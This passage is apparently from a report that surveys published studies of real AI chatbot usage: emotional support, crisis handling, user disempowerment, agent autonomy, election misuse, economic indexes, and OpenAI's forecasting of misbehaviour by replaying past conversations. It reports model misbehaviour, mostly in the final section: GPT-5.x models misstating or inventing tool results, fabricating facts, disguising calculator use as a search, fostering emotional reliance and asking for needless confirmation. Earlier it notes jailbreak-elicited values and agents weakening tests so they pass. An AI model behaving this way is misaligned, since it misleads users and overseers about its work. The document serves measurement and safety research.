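The rare cases were more useful for safety. Small clusters contained values such as dominance and amorality, which Anthropic does not want Claude to express. The researchers suspected that these values came from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They suggested that unusual values could help detect jailbreaks. The study documents no resulting change to a classifier or to Claude's training.

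### Emotional use and mental health crises

For *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), Anthropic screened about 4.5 million chats from Free and Pro accounts and found 131,484 (2.9%) in which people sought advice, counselling, companionship or roleplay for emotional reasons. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all chats.

Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Claude's labels agreed with people's 89.8% of the time, but that gives little assurance that the rate is right for behaviour this rare.

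Users' language became slightly more positive during conversations. This is weak evidence of benefit, since people often end a conversation politely and the study did not follow anyone afterwards. Alongside the results, Anthropic announced that it had begun working with ThroughLine, an online crisis support company, to improve how Claude handles such conversations. Anthropic published no comparison of Claude's replies before and after that work.

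In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined conversation data with an experiment. They ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or affectionate language, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so researchers would learn little about those most affected from an average over all conversations. The team deliberately included many heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode in the sample, so its rates do not describe ChatGPT users in general.

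For the experiment, the researchers assigned nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT by text or by voice for 28 days and to have different kinds of conversation. People who used it most reported more dependence on it. The researchers randomised the form of the conversations but not their length, so even with the experiment, the traffic data could not show whether heavy use caused the dependence or people already inclined to depend on ChatGPT used it more. The paper does not document a change to ChatGPT as a result.

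OpenAI's work on mental health crises has a much clearer outcome. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how many people show signs of a crisis in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
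| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people and 0.07% is about 560,000. The shares of messages are smaller because most people who send a message suggesting a crisis also send many messages about other things that week. Researchers comparing companies need to know whether each one reports shares of users or of messages. OpenAI also cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small changes in the definition can alter the estimates substantially.

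With advice from more than 170 clinicians, OpenAI defined good and bad responses and updated the default ChatGPT model. It estimated that responses that didn't meet its standards fell by 65% to 80% in production traffic, depending on the subject. The company gave the relative reduction but not the rates before and after the update. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and for the same traffic the first would leave ten times as many bad responses as the second.

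OpenAI also tested the new model on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company's graders judged 91% of its responses satisfactory, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 model. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Of the studies in this area, this one has the fullest record of changes to both a model and its tests.

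### Users' judgement and wellbeing

A conversation can harm someone without any sign of crisis. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) covers 1.5 million Claude conversations, most of them from a single week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways Claude might undermine a person's judgement. It could distort their picture of reality, perhaps by confirming a conspiracy theory. It could replace their values, for example by declaring a partner "toxic". Or it could take over their actions by writing messages that they send unchanged, in a situation that calls for their own judgement.

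A model rated how severe this potential was in each conversation. It rated the potential as severe for beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for values in 1 in 2,100 and for actions in 1 in 6,000. In a sample of 1.5 million, those rates correspond to about 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations. Mild forms were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. These are rates of potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows whether the user acted on what Claude wrote.

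The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than others. Ratings were lower when a conversation showed that the user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. A developer that trained its model on thumbs-up ratings alone could therefore reinforce behaviour that risks disempowering users.

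Anthropic reports that the potential for disempowerment appears to be increasing. The trend comes from conversations with user feedback, and both the people who leave feedback and the subjects they bring to Claude may have changed. The study does not identify a cause or document any specific change to Claude. In July 2026 the company introduced a feature for reflecting on how one uses Claude. It lists the feature next to the study, but this does not show that the study led to the feature.

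Developers can use surveys to learn what conversations leave out, and can match the answers to each person's use. For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with their usage data (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*). Participants rated their life satisfaction, their relationships, how capable they felt and how well they knew themselves.

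*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the amount people used AI had little connection with their wellbeing, while deliberate use had more. The strongest correlation was 0.36, between deliberate use and self-knowledge, which leaves about 87% of the variation in self-knowledge unexplained. People who know themselves well may also be better at using AI deliberately.

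Among people who answered both surveys, the average rating for feeling capable fell from 4.21 to 4.12, the only statistically significant decline. Among those aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times the average drop. In that group 25% reported losing skills, compared with 7% of people aged 45 or over. The decline could come from Claude, from a difficult job market or from who chose to reply, because only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey and the study had no comparison group of people who did not use AI. Anthropic published the study on 2 December 2026, and there is no record yet of any change to Claude as a result.

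### How much freedom people give agents

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and through its public API. One measure was how long Claude Code worked before it stopped or the user interrupted it. Most stretches lasted less than a minute, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

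New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for newer users. They may have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Alternatively, people who dislike giving an agent this freedom may stop using Claude Code before they become experienced users.

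On the API, the researchers had Claude assess nearly one million tool calls. Claude judged that 80% came from agents with some kind of safeguard, that a human appeared to be involved in 73%, and that 0.8%, or about 8,000, did something irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not see what happened in its customers' software after each call, so it could not tell whether a person checked an email before it was sent. Some of the riskiest calls may also have come from tests. The study recommends better monitoring of agents after release but reports no resulting change to Claude or its safeguards.

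### A worked case: the 2026 US midterms

Percentages of traffic are easy to misread. The election analysis in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) is small enough to use as a worked example. It used Clio, which had been renamed by then, on 250,000 conversations, which EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes as a random sample of US consumer chats from 21 to 27 September. The published percentages convert to the following numbers of conversations.

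| Subject | Share of all conversations | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | 14,375 |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | 1,275 |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | 25 |
| Requests that broke the election rules | 0.002% | 5 |

The last two numbers are much less certain than the first two. According to EconoTimes, 0.01% was the upper end of the 95% confidence interval (the range of rates that the sample supports) for voting recommendations. If so, the sample contained closer to 15 such requests than 25. If 0.002% is a direct estimate based on five violations, its 95% interval is about 0.0006% to 0.005%, an eightfold range. If it is also an upper limit, the sample may have contained only one violation or none.

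Errors in labelling could matter even more than chance. A model that wrongly marked one in 50,000 harmless conversations as a violation would produce five false cases in this sample, enough to account for the entire result. Someone inside the company can check for such errors by reading the five conversations, but an outsider can't because they have only the percentage.

How common violations seem also depends on the denominator. Five violations are 0.002% of all conversations but about 0.4% of those about elections, or 1 in 255. A developer can use the first figure to estimate its workload, since ten million conversations would contain about 200 violations at that rate. The second is better for judging how people behave when they talk to Claude about elections.

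Election-related misuse can make up a larger share of all conversations simply because more people are discussing elections, even if those users behave no worse. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share. If 0.4% of those conversations had broken the rules, as in September, election-related violations would have risen to about 0.02% of all US conversations. Anthropic says misuse remained rare.

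The same review found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. The September average of 0.01% does not show this difference. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of Claude usage data that Anthropic had released, likewise found that users sought information more than recommendations, and that they sought more information near elections. This supports Anthropic's description of ordinary use, though both rely on Anthropic's data.

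None of these rates would reveal a network like the one Anthropic found in 2024. If 300 accounts each request one unremarkable political post, every conversation may pass the check on its own, and a random sample will probably include few of these conversations. Anthropic relies on a threat intelligence team to find coordinated campaigns, according to *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

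Comparison with the previous election is also difficult. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports about 100 enforcement actions worldwide over the year, including both warnings and bans. These are actions against accounts, so they can't be compared directly with counts of conversations that break a rule. OpenAI's figures have a similar problem. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for the referrals it made that quarter. An increase in referrals could reflect a larger number of dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

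Anthropic's rules also changed between the two elections. In 2024 they prohibited promoting a candidate, and campaigning accounted for most of the violations. By April 2026 the company treated creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its tests, though deceptive campaigns were still forbidden. A lower violation rate in 2026 could therefore be due to the rule change alone.

Those tests are also the best evidence that real conversations influenced Anthropic's election work. Anthropic based 600 prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, on how people talk to Claude about elections. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. In longer simulated attempts to manipulate public opinion, the rates were 94% and 90% respectively. The lower rates suggest that single requests are an easier test than a campaign pursued over many messages.

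Anthropic made an earlier change because of its experience during the 2024 elections. France called a snap election that summer, after Claude's training data ended, so Claude could not give the right dates. Anthropic added information about this cutoff to Claude's standing instructions and to the election banner that users see. It is less clear whether the September 2026 analysis led to a change. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised voting answers tailored to each state, using information from the non-profit Democracy Works, but it did not attribute the feature to the analysis.

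The violation rate also covers only what users asked for, not whether Claude's answers were correct. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the website.

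## How usage reports measure work and the economy

AI companies also publish reports on what people use their models for. They write these mostly for economists, who want to know which jobs AI may change. Safety researchers can use the same reports to learn what work people hand over to models and how closely they supervise it. Anthropic began its series, the Anthropic Economic Index, in February 2025, and OpenAI, Google and others have since published their own studies.

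### From a conversation to a statistic

The Index sorts conversations using O\*NET, a US government database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. Suppose a café owner pastes in a draft job advertisement for a waiter and asks Claude to make it friendlier. Claude rewrites it, then shortens it when the owner asks.

A model first classifies the conversation as work-related or not. This one is about work, so it stays in the sample. If the owner had asked for help with a birthday invitation, the filter would have removed it.

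Claude then looks for the closest O\*NET task. *Where can AI be used?* (2026), which compares the methods of three AI companies, reports that Anthropic's researchers arranged the database's thousands of tasks in a three-level hierarchy, in which Claude places each conversation. Claude might place the advertisement under "Edit or rewrite existing copy as necessary", a task for professional writers. The statistics would then show one more conversation for arts and media occupations, although the user runs a café.

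Next, Claude labels how the user and the model worked together. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define five patterns and divide them into automation and augmentation:

| Pattern | What happens | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | The user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion | Automation |
| Feedback loop | The user hands over a task and comments on the result as needed | Automation |
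| Task iteration | The user and Claude work on the task together | Augmentation |
| Learning | The user asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | The user asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

The request for a shorter advertisement is a comment on the result, so this conversation is a feedback loop and counts as automation. If the owner had also contributed a few sentences, Claude could reasonably have classified the conversation as task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The Index's best-known figures depend on this fine distinction.

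Finally, software adds up the labels. In a sample of one million conversations, this one adds 0.0001 percentage points to its task's share. Anthropic publishes the shares and how often each pattern occurs within each task.

The method classifies what people ask for, which can differ from what they do for a living. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mainly for things other than management, as the café owner did. Appel and colleagues found that conversations were classified as teaching people how to look for jobs about twice as often in Washington, DC as in the US as a whole. Those users were probably more often job seekers than careers advisers.

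### The Economic Index since 2025

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) set out the original method. Anthropic has since added products and questions in *Economic primitives* (2026), the fifth report (listed on its *Economic Research* page as *Learning curves*), and the June 2026 report, the newest in the series.

| Report | Conversations from | Coverage |
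|---|---|---|
| First, February 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | More than four million Claude.ai conversations; 57% augmentation, 43% automation |
| Second, 2025 | February and March 2025 | Claude.ai again, with a newer model as classifier |
| Third, September 2025 | August 2025 | One million Claude.ai conversations, plus API traffic; first figures by country and US state; 49% automation on Claude.ai, 77% on the API |
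| *Economic primitives*, January 2026 | November 2025 | Claude.ai and the API; new measures of task complexity, skill, autonomy, success and purpose |
| *Learning curves*, 2026 | February 2026 | Further analysis with the January measures |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026, sampled every day | Chat, Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), Claude Code and the API; new labels for what Claude produced; a linked survey |

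The measured share of automation on Claude.ai rose from 43% to 49% in eight months, partly because Anthropic changed the model that assigns the labels. When Appel and colleagues ran the August data through the previous classifier, they got 45%, so the change of classifier accounts for about four of the six percentage points. They still found a significant rise in directive conversations with the older classifier, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size. Anyone tracking a misbehaviour rate over time faces the same problem if the grader changes.

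The effect of a new feature can also look like a change in what users want. The share of conversations matched to the task of searching databases and other sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49% after Anthropic gave Claude web search, but people may have wanted Claude to search all along.

The timing of a sample also affects its results. Reports before June 2026 each drew on seven days of traffic. With daily sampling, Anthropic found that the personal share of chat and Cowork conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A safety study that sampled only that week would overstate how often Claude gives tax advice.

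### Figures by country

Clio did not support analysis by geography in 2024. Appel and colleagues introduced this analysis in September 2025, with figures for more than 150 countries and every US state. Clio prompts the model to leave locations out of its summaries, so the country presumably comes from a conversation's technical record rather than its text.

To compare countries of different sizes, the report calculates an index by dividing each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. The United States accounts for 21.6% of use and about 6% of the population counted, so its index is about 3.6. Israel has the highest index, at 7, and Nigeria's is 0.2.

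Appel and colleagues include a country in these comparisons only if the sample contains at least 200 conversations from it, and a US state only if there are at least 100. They chose these minimums because small counts are unreliable, whereas Clio's aggregation threshold is meant to protect privacy. Even at the minimum, chance alone could move a country's count by about 14% in either direction and a state's by about 20%. The report also sorts countries with fewer than 200 conversations into broad tiers of use, but those placements are less certain.

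Countries differ in what people use Claude for as well as how much they use it. Coding makes up over half of use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. If Claude misreported test results in 1% of coding conversations everywhere, the fault would appear more common in India because a larger share of conversations there involves code. Researchers comparing misbehaviour rates between countries should therefore compare conversations about the same kinds of task.

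Appel and colleagues adjusted for the mix of tasks when they measured automation, or how often people delegate whole tasks to Claude. Even after this adjustment, automation was more common in countries with low Claude use. They suggest that culture, economic conditions or the habits of early adopters might explain this, but they did not test these explanations.

### Measuring work done by agents

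Labels that work for short chats may describe an hour of agentic work poorly, so for its June report Anthropic had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations and calculations scored lowest, because the request largely determines the answer. Apps, games and presentations scored highest.

Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork for 26 of 31 types of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two thirds of it came from people delegating more when asking for the same kind of thing. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of messages in chat and Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The better models used in Claude Code do not fully explain the difference in autonomy, which was still 0.26 points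 among conversations with Sonnet models.

This scale measures the model's freedom of choice, which is different from lack of supervision. If a company's software sends thousands of documents to Claude for translation and nobody reads the results, each translation task could still score low on autonomy. A safety researcher would have to look at both how much the model decides and whether anyone checks its work.

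Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines control more closely, using about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. It separated planning decisions, such as what to build, from execution decisions, such as which files to change. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

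A typical session had about four rounds. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It averaged about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions.

Anthropic checked some of the model's labels against automatic records. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code, the records showed that code had changed. This supports the labels for types of work, but it is weak evidence about who made a decision. Claude may propose an idea that the user approves one message later, and a record of changed files does not show whose decision that was. Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis on the same sessions, although METR studied coding sessions in Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers.

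The study also classified users by their apparent occupation, which the Index does not do. If a lawyer has Claude write a script that finds missing clauses in contracts, the study counts the session under legal occupations, whereas matching the task to O\*NET would probably put it under programming. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but only the first would show an economist that a lawyer was using AI. The model could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

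The tasks people used Claude Code for changed quickly over the seven months. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software, which includes deploying it and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for data analysis and writing doubled from about 10% to 20%.

Users who understood their task less well succeeded less often and gave up more often. A model rated each user's understanding, and sessions rated "novice" ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence in the record, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The model judged expertise and success from the same transcript,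 so some users may have looked more expert because their sessions went well.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenRouter

OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), used models to label about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% in about a year. The researchers could query some of the data only through a "clean room", a system that returns results without showing the underlying records. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users.

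OpenAI continues the series in *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and that coding makes up 4.6%. The number of writing requests can grow even as their share falls. If total requests doubled while writing fell from 34% to 21%, people would make about 24% more writing requests than before.

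Google published its first study of this kind, *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), in July 2026. It covers 14.65 million interactions from two weeks that April, drawn from the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, and the Gemini API. Software removed personal details, and a model separated work from other uses and summarised each interaction. The system then grouped similar summaries into clusters and dropped those with fewer than ten users.

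ATLAS then matched whole clusters to official categories. It used US occupations and O\*NET tasks for work, and the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how people spend their days, for everything else. The survey matters because only 14% of use in the app and AI Mode concerned work. Government services and civic obligations, for example, take up almost twenty times as large a share of AI use as of people's time.

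In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100 trillion tokens passing through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. They found that roleplay and coding made up large shares of the traffic and that agentic use was rising.

| Study | Traffic | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index, August 2025 data | Free and Pro accounts on Claude.ai | Conversation | 36% computing and mathematical tasks |
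| ChatGPT study and *Signals* | Accounts that individuals manage | Message | Over 70% unrelated to work in mid-2025; 4.6% coding in the 2026 update |
| ATLAS | Gemini app, AI Mode and unpaid API use | Interaction | 14% work, leaving out the API |
| OpenRouter | Requests sent through its service | Token | Large shares for roleplay and coding |

Much of the gap between 36% and 4.6% is probably due to Claude's popularity with programmers. But the two numbers also come from different years and measure different things. The OpenAI series leaves out accounts that organisations manage, which the company covers separately in work such as *How Organizations Use AI* (2026).

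Counting tokens changes the results further by giving more weight to uses that process more text. In the OpenRouter figures, a coding agent that processes 500,000 tokens counts as much as 500 chats of 1,000 tokens each. In a count of conversations, the agent would be only one of 501. Token counts are useful for estimating how much text models process, but they are little help in estimating how many people use models for a given task.

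The choice of categories can reverse a study's main conclusion. The Index would count the café owner's conversation as automation. The same conversation would fit Google's "Review and Refinement" category, which Google treats as collaboration. Iscenko and colleagues report that attempts to automate a task from start to finish make up less than 10% of conversations about non-routine cognitive work. Anthropic's much higher figures for automation are compatible with that finding, because its definition also includes tasks that a user hands over and then corrects.

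Google's sample also leaves out much of the traffic where automation seems most likely. It excludes the content of paid API requests and all use of Google Workspace and Antigravity, the company's agentic coding tool. On Anthropic's API, 77% of use was automated, compared with about half on Claude.ai. The ATLAS finding is therefore good evidence about people typing questions to Gemini, but much weaker evidence about how far businesses have automated their work.

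### Comparing the reports with outside evidence

A survey of workers suggests that these classifications miss some kinds of work almost entirely. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample which tasks they used AI for. They compared the answers with figures from chat records and found that those figures overcounted generic activities shared by many occupations.

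*Worker AI Use Logs Correlate 0.11 With Actual Tasks* (Voss, 2026) found a correlation as low as 0.10 between the survey and chat records from OpenAI and Microsoft. At that level, one measure explains about 1% of the variation in the other. The chat records showed no use of AI for directing an organisation's operations, an activity that covers 43% of workers. A manager who asks AI for a tactful email about a missed deadline may report in a survey that AI helps run the team, while the classifier labels the chat only as a request to write an email.

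The survey also has limits. It counts each worker who uses AI for a task once, whereas a chat record counts every conversation, and workers may misremember or exaggerate. Safety researchers should be especially careful with claims that nobody uses a model for some kind of decision, because a classifier may have labeled that use as writing or research.

How often people use AI for a task also differs from how much the task matters to them. In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 207,049 research sessions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions, but that the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

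In August 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions launched the AI Observatory, which offers a comparison that does not depend on a company's own records. Anka Reuel, who leads it with Shayne Longpre, said "there is no independent source to corroborate" the companies' reports. Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that the team pooled 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets whose users had consented. The conversations came from 5,000 people and 52 models between 2023 and 2025.

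The Observatory's researchers found that Anthropic's work filter would remove about 48% of these conversations. In Anthropic's June report, more than 80% of conversations that produced creative writing, personal guidance or recipes were for personal use, so such a filter would probably remove most of them. At weekends, when work use drops, people ask more for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Bad advice on several of these subjects can do serious harm, so safety researchers should not treat the Index's task statistics as a summary of everything people ask Claude. Since January 2026, Anthropic has also labelled conversations by purpose, which makes some personal use visible.

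The 48% figure describes the pool precisely but is a poor estimate for any particular product. The margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points if the conversations were independent, but it is somewhat wider because each person contributed about five on average. Much more uncertainty comes from who took part and how the seven datasets recruited them. The same kind of filter would remove over 70% of ChatGPT messages and about 86% of conversations in Google's sample if it used each company's own definition of work and personal use.

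The pool is also too small for many safety questions. It averages about 470 conversations per model, so a fault that occurs in 1 in 1,000 of a model's conversations would more likely than not be absent from that model's share. Many of the models are old, and the sample ends before the growth in agentic use during 2026. The pooled datasets also still differ from one another. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) shows that a classifier can tell public datasets apart even when it compares conversations with matching topics and purposes.

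A project at Rutgers University has far more data. For *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the US agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations for a year, and the researchers analysed 3.4 million conversations from the adult participants. Health was the most common of 28 subjects, at about one conversation in ten. The participants volunteered and the data cover only ChatGPT, but the researchers can follow the same people over time and choose the questions themselves instead of relying on OpenAI.

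### What safety researchers can use

Usage reports can help a developer choose what to test. Claude Code users spent a growing share of sessions operating software, work in which a wrong command can take down a live system. Tests designed to match usage in October 2025, when a third of sessions were about fixing code, would have given that work too much weight by the following April.

The reports also help convert a rate per action into a rate per session. A session of four rounds with ten actions each has about 40 actions. If an agent does something unauthorised in 0.1% of its actions, and each action carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one such action in a session is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^40, or about 3.9%. The risk probably clusters in certain tasks, which would lower the share of affected sessions. Even so, a fault that is rare per action can affect many users.

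None of these studies set out to measure misbehaviour. The label "automation" describes what happened in the transcript, so the user may have checked the result carefully or not at all. If a coding agent weakens a test until it passes, the passing test may count as evidence that the session succeeded. To find such cases, a researcher would need to check separately whether the agent changed the test and whether it told the user.

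The largest gap is in the work with the least supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code study excludes non-interactive sessions, in which a program starts the agent and there may be nobody to interrupt it. Anthropic says these sessions make up a substantial share of activity.

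## How to forecast a new model's failures by replaying past conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how often it will misbehave, but there is no usage data from that model yet. OpenAI estimates this rate with a method called deployment simulation. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The part before the cut is called a conversation prefix.

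In December 2025, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll described an early version of the method, which OpenAI called production evaluations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave the full account and tested the forecasts in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026.

### The five steps

Suppose a tenant asks ChatGPT about a rent increase, reads the answer and then writes, "What is £1,140 plus 6.5%?" OpenAI would use this conversation in a forecast as follows.

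1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent traffic. If they pick the tenant's second message, they keep the conversation up to that point and discard the older model's answer and everything after it.
2. The candidate model, meaning the one awaiting release, answers the message under conditions as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
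4. The researchers add any important new kinds to the list and fix a grader prompt for each. The share of replies that a grader marks is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic from the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browsing tool as a calculator and presented this as a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The candidate model might do the same when it answers the tenant. The sum may be right, but the model would mislead the tenant about where it came from.

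In the paper's notation, X is the candidate model, Y is the older model and *c* is a kind of misbehaviour. *r*_c(X → Y) is the misbehaviour rate when X replies to prefixes from conversations with Y. For example, GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 means that GPT-5.4 answered messages originally sent to GPT-5.2. *r*_c(X) is the rate in X's real traffic, and the forecast is that it will equal *r*_c(X → Y).

The researchers sample individual messages, so these rates are per reply, and long conversations supply more of the prefixes. The rates also describe the model alone. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, users should see fewer violations than the forecast suggests because ChatGPT has other safeguards that stop some bad replies.

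### Testing the forecasts on the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they reply. For this test, the team excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all conversations from employees, business accounts, the API and the coding agent Codex. The results therefore apply to typed consumer chats from people who let OpenAI use their data.

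The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as when the model invents tool results or claims to have finished work it has not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers made their forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they publicly registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

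After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two mistakes. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The wrong figure made simulation look better than it was. Public registration lets outsiders see what OpenAI predicted and when, but they have to trust the company's figures for the real rates, because only the company can measure them.

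The researchers compared simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One uses what OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. The other assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one did.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A developer first wants to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content that the hard prompts cover, the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts.

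Three of the hard prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. No model up to and including GPT-5.4 failed the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change each time. In real traffic, the rate of extremism failures rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the hard prompts in seven of ten. Simulation still did better, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

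To compare the rates themselves, the researchers used symmetric multiplicative error, which is max(*r*₁/*r*₂, *r*₂/*r*₁) for a forecast *r*₁ and a real rate *r*₂. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 both have an error of 2×. A perfect forecast has an error of 1×. The researchers calculated the rate for *K* cases in *N* replies as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1) instead of *K*/*N*, so that a count of zero would not produce an infinite error. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× over all forecasts.

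The following table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of simulation | Error of reusing GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
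| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The forecast for tool results is the kind of warning a developer would want. Before anyone had looked at the real figures, it showed that false statements about tools would triple.

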